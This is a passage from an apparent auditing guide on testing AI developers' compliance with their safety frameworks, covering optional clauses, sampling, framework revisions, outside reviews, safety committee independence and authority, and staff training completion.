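An auditor can ask whether a developer follows its framework, and whether following it would be enough to keep the risks acceptable. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) call the first a compliance review and the second an adequacy review, and deal only with compliance. The Code requires signatories to assess both, and calls compliance "adherence". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also combines the two, proposing that outside auditors verify a developer's claims and evaluate its practices against relevant standards.

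OpenAI's treatment of harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model to interfere in elections, shows why the difference matters. The Code requires signatories to define measurable tiers for four risks, including this one. OpenAI's public framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may deal with the risk better than testing beforehand.

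OpenAI's public framework has no tiers for manipulation, so an auditor who checks only whether OpenAI follows it could miss an apparent gap between the framework and the Code. The auditor should compare the two and then request the complete framework, because OpenAI describes the public document as a summary of the one it maintains for the EU. If the complete version has no tiers for manipulation either, the auditor should report the gap to the board and include OpenAI's argument for monitoring.

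Checking whether a company complies with its framework is easier than judging whether the framework is adequate, and companies tend to promise audits of compliance alone. Stelling and colleagues criticized G42's commitment for this. To judge adequacy, an auditor needs a standard from outside the framework, such as a risk limit set by the board, a requirement in the Code or the practice of other developers. METR (2025) has published a template framework, drawn mainly from the Code and partly from SB 53, which could help an auditor notice missing sections. But METR warns that it doesn't consider the template state of the art or believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a framework could match every section of the template and still be inadequate.

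### "May" and "as appropriate"

Some framework clauses are impossible to break. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" when it assesses risks or safeguards, so it complies whether or not it consults anyone. Homewood and colleagues found similar wording in Anthropic's 2025 framework, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model. Google DeepMind wrote that it expected its security measures "to evolve substantially", without specifying how it would choose the new ones.

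A commitment to act "as appropriate" is still a duty, but the developer judges what it requires. Under OpenAI's framework, staff investigate, escalate and remedy potential safety incidents "as appropriate according to the procedures" in an incident response plan. The auditor should obtain that plan because it may contain deadlines and named roles to test.

Sometimes a law requires what a developer's framework leaves optional. OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations of a model between full assessments, but the Code requires signatories to run such evaluations at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life, and to describe and justify those points in their framework. OpenAI's public summary suggests two trigger points, the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that a model's risks have changed. An auditor can list every time either one arose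 during the year and check whether an evaluation followed.

The Code also defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. Where the Code uses the word, the auditor can ask why staff thought a measure would work, because convenience alone doesn't meet the definition.

If no other document creates a duty, the auditor can test the recorded reasons. Suppose a developer consulted outside experts about one model but not about a more capable one three months later. The auditor would ask who made each decision, when, and on what grounds. Records should exist because the Code requires signatories to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation. Signatories don't have to store these records in one place but must be able to compile them if the EU's AI Office asks. An auditor could make the same request as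 a drill and time the response. If staff can't produce any reasons, the finding is a missing record under the Code, not a breach of the consultation clause, which allowed the developer not to consult anyone.

If a clause contains nothing to test, the auditor should report it as untestable, because counting it as a pass would inflate the result. For example, if a framework has 40 commitments, 20 of them untestable, and the developer has kept 15 of the other 20, its pass rate is 75%. An auditor who counts the untestable commitments as passes would report 35 out of 40, or 88%.

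Homewood and colleagues recommend that reviewers list the commitments that need more precise wording, and that developers replace optional clauses with conditional ones. "We may consult experts" could become "if a model reaches tier 2 for biological risk, two outside biologists will review the safeguards before release".

Developers have an honest reason to keep some discretion, since nobody can foresee every model and a rigid rule may force staff to do pointless work. A less honest reason is to avoid fines. California can now fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a cautious lawyer will prefer "may" to "will". A board should therefore ask which requirements each new version of the framework makes optional.

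### One commitment, from clause to exception

Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to assess a commitment. A reviewer can grade it as written, which is cheap but leaves a lot to interpretation. The company can translate it into controls for the reviewer to check. The company can also describe the process behind the commitment at five levels of maturity and set a target, usually the third level. For a commitment to forecast dangerous capabilities, a company at the third level would forecast consistently and use the forecasts fully in decisions about preparedness. A maturity scale suits work with no obvious pass or fail, but it is expensive and can put too much weight on improving processes when a single fix would do.

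Translating objectives into controls gives the clearest tests, but a company can choose controls that don't achieve the objective. Homewood and colleagues use the example of an objective that a safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe, should remain accurate after release. Their five mock controls include appointing two people to monitor the safety case and holding a meeting after each release. A company could carry out all five while the safety case still relied on a safeguard that somebody had switched off. An auditor should also test the objective directly by checking whether several of the safety case's claims are still true.

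The following example starts from a real commitment in OpenAI's framework, but the audit is invented.

| Step | What the auditor writes down |
|---|---|
| Clause | The developer documents why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold |
| Criterion | By the time of release, a document exists for the version released, with reasons for each risk and conditions specific enough for someone to notice if they come true |
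| Full list of cases | All seven covered models and substantially changed versions released during the year |
| Evidence | The justifications and their edit histories, the release logs, and the evaluation results that the justifications cite |
| Test | Compare the dates, match the version assessed with the version released, and trace each reason to its evidence |
| Exception | No document, a document finished after release, a document about another version, or one that omits the reasons or the conditions |

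The clause in OpenAI's framework has no deadline, so the auditor takes one from the Code. Signatories must give the AI Office a report containing the justification by the time they put a model on the market. They can sometimes send the full report up to 15 business days late, but they must still provide an interim report that includes the justification.

The list of cases to test needs the most care. The auditor has to draw it from a source other than the safety team's folder of justifications, such as the deployment logs or the price list that customers see. A release with no justification would be missing from that folder, so testing the folder's contents would never reveal it. If the framework covers models that staff use only inside the company, the auditor has to find those too.

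The auditor should also decide what counts as an exception before looking at any evidence. Suppose six of the seven releases pass, but the seventh went out on 3 March and its justification is dated 5 March. The manager explains that everyone had agreed on the reasons beforehand, and messages from 2 March support this. The release is still an exception, because the criterion required a document by the time of release. The auditor can mention the messages when explaining how serious the exception is.

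Passing this test shows that the developer wrote down its reasons in time, but the reasons may be bad. A good next step is to check whether any condition that would invalidate them has occurred. If a justification depends on attackers having no reliable jailbreak, for example, the auditor can find out whether anyone has published one since. The Code requires signatories to update their report if such a condition occurs.

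### How many cases to test

Seven releases are few enough to examine one by one. Other commitments, such as the two-person approval rule for access to the model weights, involve thousands of cases. An auditor who tests a random sample of these cases needs to know how much a sample with no violations shows about the rest.

Suppose a fraction p of all accesses break the rule. A randomly chosen access is then clean with probability 1 − p, and if there are many accesses, a sample of n is entirely clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor looks for the exception rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

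(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value of p is the 95% upper bound on the exception rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of drawing a sample with no exceptions would be less than 5%.

| Random cases tested, with no exceptions | 95% upper bound on the exception rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

A rule that fails one time in ten could still produce 25 clean cases. In a sample of 59, one exception raises the upper bound on the failure rate from just under 5% to about 7.8%. To keep the bound below 5% with one exception, the auditor would have needed a sample of 93. The auditor should fix the sample size in advance, because these figures no longer apply if the auditor keeps adding cases until the result looks acceptable.

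Whether 5% is good enough depends on the harm. If staff accessed the weights 4,000 times in a year, almost 200 of those accesses could have lacked a second approval even if a sample of 59 was clean, and a thief may need only one access to steal the weights. Continuous auditing is the better test here because it covers all 4,000, and the auditor can keep sampling for checks that need human judgment.

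The formula also requires random selection from the full list, so it doesn't apply to 25 cases that a manager picked. Even a random sample can mislead if exceptions cluster, for example in the week before a launch, when staff are rushed. An auditor who suspects this should take a separate sample from that week.

Major releases are too few and too important to sample. Suppose a developer makes six in a year, and one has a faulty risk assessment. An auditor who picks three at random has a 50% chance of missing it, and it might concern the most dangerous model of the year. When a developer has only a handful of major releases a year, the auditor should test them all and can then report the exact number of exceptions. There is also little reason to leave out any controls when an objective has only five, although Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers test a random set for each objective.

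### When the framework changes during the year

Safety frameworks often change during the year being audited. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, *Version 3.1* (2026) on 2 April and *Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. An audit of the 2026 calendar year would involve at least four sets of criteria, including the version in force in January.

Changes between versions can be large. The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, included a commitment to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, describes the February version as a substantial update. An auditor who applied the July text to a January decision could blame staff for breaking a rule that did not yet exist, or miss a breach of a rule that Anthropic had since removed.

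The auditor should keep a table of the versions of each law and safety framework, with their effective dates and the exact wording of each clause, and judge each decision by the version in force on the day it was made. If a model's assessment began under one version and ended under another, the auditor should look for a transitional rule. If there isn't one, the auditor can test the case against both versions and report any difference.

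Auditors should also test revisions to the framework. Under SB 53, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, and signatories must give the AI Office the update within five business days of approving it. Checking these deadlines is simple, but comparing the revisions with the release schedule reveals more, because a developer can relax a threshold days before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one and still comply with its framework. The auditor should tell the board about every release that would have failed under the previous version, and check who approved the change and whether they knew about the coming release.

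Auditors must also establish which document has legal force. Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with California's SB 53, announced in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). OpenAI also has a separate document designated under SB 53, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, while its older *Preparedness Framework* covers practices that may go beyond the law. Breaking a promise that appears only in the older document might not lead to a fine for non-compliance, but the board will still want to know about it. If the company has publicly claimed to keep the promise, SB 53's ban on misleading statements may also apply.

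### Compliance reviews by outsiders

From 2028, the Illinois law will also require large developers to have outsiders do some of this testing. Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm that could do it. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have long experience of compliance work and of handling confidential information, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research understand frontier AI but have less of this experience, and as of 2025 had never carried out a compliance review. Consultancies, law firms, security auditors and specialist AI auditors each lack something important too. The researchers therefore favour combinations, such as an accounting firm working with an evaluation firm, despite the higher cost and the risk that neither feels responsible for the result.

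They set out three levels of ambition for a voluntary review. In the most basic, an accounting firm reads high-level documents such as organisation charts and board minutes, and grades the framework's commitments as written. The most comprehensive review is annual and uses all kinds of evidence, including system logs and tests of the model. The company also delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. The basic version would add little for a board that already has internal auditors, who should have read those documents. It would also fall short of the Illinois law, which gives the outside auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The developer may protect its secrets by requiring the auditor to read them on its premises or by restricting note-taking.

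The evidence that such reviews improve compliance comes from other industries. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they had kept from senior management. But according to other research, people may stay silent for fear of retaliation, or join in a group's dishonesty when everyone shares the reward. When a developer's staff own shares, a successful release is such a reward. Private interviews and whistleblower protections can help, but neither removes the financial interest.

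Reviewers can also be too lenient because they want to keep a large client. The Illinois law prohibits payment that depends on the audit's result, and it bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year. The phrase "substantially complied" also leaves a lot of room for lenient interpretation. An internal auditor can reduce that room by giving the external reviewers a full list of cases and a record of every exception, including those that management disputed.

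Homewood and colleagues recommend an internal compliance review before the external audit, so that the company can find and fix problems cheaply. Developers have all of 2027 to do this. Illinois law will require them to have a framework from the same day it requires them to hire an auditor, so an external audit in early 2028 could examine only a few weeks of compliance with the framework requirement. Internal auditors who had already tested a year of decisions under the California and New York laws could show the board far more evidence.

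## Testing safety committees: membership, authority and decisions

Stelling and colleagues concluded from the twelve safety frameworks they studied that chief executives usually keep wide discretion over releasing a model, without enough challenge from the board. Some of the committees around the chief executive can only give advice, while at least one can stop a release. An auditor therefore has to establish what powers a committee has before testing how it uses them.

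### Who can stop a release

| Body | Members | Power over a release | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Dario Amodei and a designated member of staff | Make the final decision in most cases | The board, by instructing or replacing the chief executive |
| Anthropic's board safety and risk committee | Directors | Helps to oversee model safety and security | Depends on the committee's charter |
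| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Up to five trustees with no shares in Anthropic | Must approve some risk reports; elects four of seven directors | Founders and employees acting together |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI staff | Recommends safeguards | The chief executive |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation | Can halt a release | No OpenAI executive |

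Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Under the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the report's risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with the plans that depend on it. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Trust, which normally hear about the decision only after management has made it.

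The one exception involves marginal risk analysis, which Anthropic sometimes uses to argue that its models add relatively little danger given the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. But the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so the officer may decide whether their own decision needs approval. An auditor can check these calls by rereading each report that did not go for approval with the comparisons to competitors crossed out. If the remaining argument doesn't justify going ahead, the board and the Trust should have voted on the report.

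The Trust's other powers are mostly indirect. It can replace directors, who can replace executives, but that takes much longer than releasing a model. An April change to the policy also lets the Trust request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

Less is public about the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board. Citing the company's share prospectus, Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that the committee helps oversee model safety and security. That role could range from reading a quarterly summary to vetoing a launch. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, had seen no explicit requirement to leave release decisions to the board. An internal auditor can quickly establish what authority the committee has by reading its charter.

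At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee has a clearer veto. It sits within the foundation that controls the company. According to Stokel-Walker, a 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general explicitly authorizes this committee to halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the decision. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI's leaders can also decide without the group's participation.

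For European purposes, OpenAI assigns oversight of systemic risk to the board of its Irish subsidiary. An auditor should compare the papers the Irish directors receive with those sent to the committee in the US, because the Irish board can provide little oversight if it sees only a summary of the committee's papers.

### What the published scores measure

Stelling and colleagues also scored companies on whether they had a management risk committee, meaning a group of managers dedicated to risk. G42 scored 90%. Meta scored 25% for mentioning a specific leadership team, and the other ten companies scored 0%.

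G42's committee is its Frontier AI Governance Board. Despite the name, its members are all G42 managers: the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. They receive detailed results of capability evaluations at least every six months. The 90% score is for having a formal committee with named posts, and a board of directors shouldn't read it as a measure of independence.

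OpenAI's 0% should also be interpreted with care, because the same study gave the company 90% for having an advisory committee, its Safety Advisory Group, and 90% for oversight by a board committee. Naver also scored 90% for board oversight because its board or risk management committee makes the final decisions. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for board oversight. Anthropic scored 25% because its framework at the time mentioned no board risk committee, but that score is out of date because the prospectus mentions one.

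Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive risk officer, although the researchers couldn't tell whether the Responsible Scaling Officer makes decisions or challenges them. Under the current policy, the officer does some of both. The officer approves deployment decisions with the chief executive, oversees how staff carry out the policy, and receives reports that somebody has broken it. An auditor should therefore treat the officer as a decision-maker and look elsewhere for an independent check. Anthropic has partly allowed for this by requiring that at least one recipient of any report about the officer's own conduct be a director.

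### Independence

An auditor can use the membership list to count how many committee members work for the developer or report to another member. The list doesn't show financial interests, so the auditor also needs share records and members' declarations. Anthropic requires external reviewers of its risk reports to have no financial interest in the company and no family member, romantic partner or housemate working there. An auditor could apply the same criterion to a safety committee and count how many members meet it.

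OpenAI has tried to separate its safety committee from the business. The chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who became a foundation director in September 2026, attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. But many of the foundation's directors sit on both boards, and the foundation owns 26% of the company. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was hard for people in that position not to be dazzled by the potential profits. Even a director who sits only on the foundation's board is responsible for an organisation whose stake rises in value when OpenAI does.

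It also matters who chose the members. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post about the company's charter, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Minutes of the Trust's meetings might show how trustees discussed the candidates, but only interviews are likely to reveal whether an outside member phones the chief executive before each vote, or has ever spoken to a safety researcher without a manager present.

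### Expertise

A list of members and their careers shows what expertise a committee has. Anthropic planned a Trust whose members would have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined. The astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) judges that the Trust still looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety.

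A safety committee needs at least one member who can recognise a weak evaluation. It also needs members who will insist on an explanation they understand, and they don't have to be machine learning researchers. The minutes may show who asked about the tests and whether anyone followed up a vague answer. In an interview, the auditor can show a member a paper they voted for and ask which result would have changed their vote. A member who can't say was relying on someone else's judgement. The auditor should find out whose, because the committee added no expertise of its own if it relied on the team proposing the release.

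### Authority

An auditor learns about a committee's formal authority from its charter, which should specify whether the committee can block a release, delay it or attach conditions, and whether anyone can override its decisions. A membership list is little help, since even a committee of very senior people may be purely advisory.

Directors with formal authority can also make a lawful decision and be unable to enforce it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, he returned within four days, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, so the episode offers little evidence of how a safety veto would fare.

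Sharma, an adviser on AI standards, proposes a financial test of a safety committee's authority. Before the board approves a launch, the chief financial officer would model a 90-day delay, including continuing computing bills, obligations to customers and the effect on executives' pay. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, the committee has little real power to use its veto. An auditor can ask to see this calculation and, if nobody has made one, report that the board doesn't know whether the company can afford to delay the launch.

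Sharma also wants any executive who overrides a pause to record the reasons before the release. The auditor can check this by comparing the date of the record with the date of the release. For a committee that has never paused anything, a rehearsal would be more informative. The auditor would give members an invented test result a few days before a mock release, then watch whom they call and whether anyone can lock the release system.

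### Quorum and attendance

Suppose a safety committee has four independent members and three executives, and its quorum, the number who must be present for a valid vote, is four. Independents are a majority of the members but may not be a majority at a given meeting. If all three executives and two independents attend, the executives can pass a proposal by themselves. If only four members attend, there could be just one independent among them.

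How often this happens depends on who turns up. Executives are likely to attend because they work at the company and want the decision. Suppose all three always come, while each independent comes to three meetings out of four and their absences are unrelated:

| Independents present | Probability | Votes, independents to executives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32% | 4 to 3 |
| 3 | 42% | 3 to 3 |
| 2 | 21% | 2 to 3 |
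| 1 | 5% | 1 to 3 |
| 0 | under 1% | No quorum |

Independent members would have a majority at fewer than a third of the meetings. The vote could be tied at another 42%, so it would matter a great deal whether the chair has a casting vote and whether the chair is an executive.

To test a real committee, the auditor works out who was present for each decision, accounting for anyone who left early. Average attendance could be 75% even if three independents missed the meeting about the year's most dangerous model. The simplest remedy is to let executives attend and speak but not vote. A developer could also require independents to outnumber the executives present, but in this example one independent's absence would then delay an urgent decision unless an executive stepped out.

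### Papers received in time

Members can't challenge a release if they receive 200 pages the night before the vote. The auditor checks how long before the meeting the papers went out, and whether members voted on the version they had read. Document systems often log who opened a file. The auditor can use those logs to prove that a member never opened the paper, but not to prove that a member who opened it also read it.

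Late evidence can harm a board's decision as much as late papers can. When Anthropic commissions a full outside review of a risk report, it sends the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The board could therefore approve the report before any reviewer has replied. Anthropic plans to work towards having the reviews finished first and may eventually require it. Until then, an auditor should record, for each approval, whether the directors had the outside review at the time.

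### Dissent on the record

Unanimous minutes may mean that everyone agreed, or that the secretary left out the argument. To find out, the auditor compares the minutes with members' written comments and earlier drafts, then interviews the members one at a time. The auditor can ask each member to describe the last time they disagreed with a proposal and what happened next. If three members remember an objection that isn't in the minutes, the record is unreliable. If no one can remember disagreeing, the auditor has more reason to doubt that the committee is challenging anyone.

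Objections can also disappear before they reach the committee. Anthropic's policy requires management to collect internal feedback on each risk report and pass it to the board and the Trust. An auditor could get the original comments from the staff who wrote them and compare them with what the directors received. The comparison may show, for example, that a researcher's comment that "this evaluation does not support the conclusion" was changed to "some reviewers suggested further work".

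### Twelve approvals and no changes

If a safety committee approved all twelve releases it considered last year as proposed, it may be approving them without review, but a careful committee could have the same record. A committee that never reads its papers would approve all twelve every time. One that finds something to change in one proposal out of ten would have a 28% chance of approving all twelve unchanged (0.9^12), and one that finds something to change in one out of five would have a 7% chance (0.8^12).

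The record is therefore some evidence that the committee is a rubber stamp. The strength of that evidence depends on how many proposals a careful committee would have changed. An auditor might start by considering a rubber stamp and a careful committee equally likely. If a careful committee would change one proposal in ten, the twelve approvals raise the probability of a rubber stamp from 50% to 78%. If it would change one in five, the probability rises to 94%. Both figures assume that the twelve decisions were independent.

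The calculation doesn't measure how good the proposals were when they reached the committee. Staff who expect hard questions may fix a weak evaluation before submitting it, so an effective committee has nothing left to change. But the twelve may have been the easy cases, with the doubtful models released to customers without going through the committee.

The auditor can look outside the minutes for evidence of whether the committee affects decisions. This includes comparing the agendas with a full list of releases from the deployment logs, looking for withdrawn items, and asking staff what they changed because they knew the committee would ask about it. A dated draft showing that an engineer added a safeguard the week before the meeting is good evidence that the committee matters, and much stronger than a manager's general assurance that it "keeps everyone honest".

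The auditor should also look for changes that the committee ought to have made but did not. For example, if one of the twelve papers relied on a safeguard that staff already knew to be unreliable, the auditor should check whether any member asked about it. One missed flaw of that kind is better evidence of the quality of the committee's review than the number of approvals. The number of changes can also mislead, because a committee may reword every paper without ever affecting a release. The auditor should count changes that delayed a model, added a safeguard or narrowed the group of people who could use it.

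### Can the board be the third line?

In 2024, Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the company's board formed the third, independent line in the Three Lines Model, with support from the Trust and outside partners. He reasoned that the board offered the perspective of people who had not developed or carried out the company's safety plans.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, called Bowman's description misleading. The board then consisted of two executives, an investor and one other person, and the chief executive was certainly involved in the plans. Stein-Perlman added that the Trust, which was supposed to make the board independent, had no expertise in AI safety at the time. Defenders of the description replied that the Trust would have the right to choose three of five directors from that November, and that it was fair to call such a board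 independent. But the Trust had been slow to use its rights. It gained the power to appoint its first director in autumn 2023 but did not do so until May 2024.

Anthropic has since announced that directors chosen by the Trust became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, a pharmaceutical executive, joined the board. One of those directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and loops found his seat still vacant in early October. The Trust had chosen three of the six remaining directors, so it went several months without a majority, though it kept its right to elect one. The chief executive had the deciding say in a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest.

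Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Under its prospectus, a company owned by the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes for the directors whom the Trust doesn't elect. The chair is Daniela Amodei, who is also Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. Sharma notes that one of the seats in the Trust's majority requires additional approval. An auditor should find out who gives that approval, because without that seat the Trust can fill only three of the seven seats. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust.

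Stein-Perlman's objection was strong in 2024 but is weaker now that the Trust can choose most of the directors. Even a fully independent board would be a poor third line, however, because the board is the body that needs the assurance, and part-time directors won't do detailed checks such as matching access logs against approvals.

Bowman's description is more defensible if the board commissions the outside partners to do the checking. Anthropic has moved partway toward this, and its policy now provides for regular internal reviews and a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures, as well as the reviews the Trust can request. An auditor should ask who carries out the internal reviews and whom those reviewers report to, because management would be reviewing its own work if the Responsible Scaling Officer led them.

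### Evidence from banks

There are too few frontier developers and too few disasters for anyone to measure whether safety committees prevent harm. Researchers have studied a similar question in banking, where the 2008 financial crisis tested hundreds of firms at once.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored the strength of the risk function at large US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. The score reflected whether a bank had a chief risk officer, how senior and well paid that person was compared with other executives, whether an independent member of the board's risk committee had banking experience, and how often the committee met. They measured tail risk, the danger of extreme losses, by a bank's average share return on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher score one year had lower tail risk the next. Banks with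 high scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

This suggests that committees may help, but it doesn't prove that they caused the difference. A bank whose owners dislike risk may both appoint a powerful risk officer and make safer loans. The index also combines the officer's status with the committee's features, so it can't show that adding a committee alone would help.

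Evidence on independent directors is less favourable. David Erkens, Mingyi Hung and Pedro Matos studied 296 financial firms in 30 countries for *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (2012) and found that firms with more independent boards had worse share returns during the crisis. They attributed this to those boards raising more new capital, which protected lenders at the expense of existing shareholders. If so, the independent directors may have made their firms safer but less profitable. An AI developer's board could face the same trade-off when it delays a release, so an auditor shouldn't use the share price to judge the directors' performance.

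Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 even though its board had a risk committee. The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) blamed the bank's directors and managers first, then the Fed's own supervisors. The bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. When its models showed that rising interest rates could cost it more than its limits allowed, managers changed the models' assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits, which lowered the measured risk without making the bank safer. The review found that the board did not get adequate information about risk from management or hold management to account. The bank also did not factor risk into executives' bonuses.

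An auditor at an AI developer could look for each of these problems. The auditor could check how long the senior risk post has been empty and whether the people proposing a release are paid more if it goes out on time. The auditor could also check whether anyone changed an evaluation's method just after a model crossed a threshold, and whether the committee knew.

The statistical results apply less well to AI developers. Thousands of investors reprice a bank's risk every day, but nobody has a comparable measure of the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. Banks also have decades of losses to learn from. Ellul and Yerramilli's index could mislead too, because it uses a chief risk officer's high pay as a sign of influence. If a developer pays its risk officer largely in shares, high pay also gives the officer more to lose from stopping a release.

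## Testing safety training: completion and what staff can do

A safety committee can only act on problems it hears about, so engineers have to recognise when a test result matters under the safety framework and know whom to tell. Developers train staff to do this. The figure a board is most likely to see is the completion rate, which is the share of people assigned a course whom the training system has marked as finished.

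The completion figure shows that someone assigned the course and a computer recorded people finishing it. It doesn't show that they understood the material, remember it or do anything differently. The figure can also mislead about completion itself, so an auditor should check how the developer calculated it.

### A completion rate of 97%

Suppose a developer has 2,400 staff and reports that 97% have finished its course on the safety framework, leaving 72 who have not. If most of the 72 work in sales or catering, the gap hardly matters. But if they include 12 of the 40 people who approve releases or change safeguards, completion is only 70% among the staff whose mistakes could do the most harm.

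The auditor should identify those 40 people from approval records and system permissions. Job titles are a poor guide, because an engineer may have gained permission two years ago to switch off a classifier and kept that permission after changing teams.

The auditor then compares the date each person finished with the date they first used their authority, and checks which version of the framework their course covered. In the invented example, this lowers the figure twice more:

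| Condition, added to those above it | People who meet it | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the course | 28 | 70% |
| Finished before first approving a release or changing a safeguard | 24 | 60% |
| Took a version that covers the current framework | 14 | 35% |

A course goes out of date when the framework it covers changes. Someone who took a course on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in January 2026 learned a version that no longer applied in March. Retraining everybody after each revision would waste a lot of time, since some changes affect few people. For example, a revision in May changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which matters to staff who test for that risk but hardly at all to payroll clerks. The auditor can list the duties that each revision changed and check whether the people with those duties heard about it.

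Contractors may be missing from the figure if the training system takes its names from the payroll. If 300 contractors work on the same systems and 90 of them have taken the course, including all 300 lowers the company-wide rate from 97% to 90%. The auditor should also ask whether the company has excused anyone from the course, such as new starters or people on leave, and whether any of them had access to the model weights while excused.

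### Does training change what people do?

Cybersecurity provides unusually good evidence on this, because an employer can send its staff a fake phishing email and count how many click the link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed ten such emails that UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, used over eight months in 2023. The data covered 19,789 employees, who each received about one a month.

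All of them had to take a yearly online security course that focused heavily on this kind of deception, and on average 84% of employees were up to date. The researchers found no significant relationship between how recently people had finished the course and whether they clicked. People whose training had lapsed clicked about as often as people who had taken it within the past month.

This part of the study was not randomised and had no comparison group of staff whom the employer had never assigned the course, so the researchers would have missed any permanent benefit the course gave everyone. Earlier research makes such a benefit unlikely. In studies that Ho and colleagues review, people scored better on security quizzes straight after training but returned to their old level within four or five months.

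The employer also ran a randomised trial of lessons that appear as soon as someone clicks on a simulated phishing email. Four groups received different kinds of lesson, and a control group saw only an error page. On average, the groups with lessons clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. This effect was statistically significant but very small compared with the differences between emails. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a fake Outlook password message, while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy.

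People barely looked at the lessons, which is one likely reason for the small effect. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who received one but didn't finish. Careful people may be more likely to finish lessons, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who finished a static page did no better afterwards.

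Their review of earlier research found mixed results. Most laboratory studies found that phishing training works, but they used volunteers, who in one study spent 15 minutes on the material. Randomised trials in workplaces have been less encouraging. Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that those who received training clicked more often than those who didn't. In a smaller follow-up, training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning of the consequences of clicking again, so a short reminder may work as well as training.

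These results apply only partly to an AI developer. People click on links quickly and out of habit, whereas deciding whether an evaluation should stop a release can take days, and staff can consult the procedure as they decide. Training might help more with that kind of decision. A developer could test this by giving a new course to a randomly chosen half of its staff in March, asking everyone the same questions in May, and giving the course to the rest in June. Until someone has run such a test, a board has little reason to assume that completing a course has changed anyone's behaviour.

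### What Boeing measured

American prosecutors already look beyond training completion when they decide whether to charge a company and how large a penalty to seek. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells them to consider whether employees learned the subject, what the company did about those who failed the test, and whether it evaluated the training's effect on behaviour or operations. Prosecutors also ask whether "gatekeepers", such as people with approval authority, know what misconduct to look for and when and how to escalate a concern.

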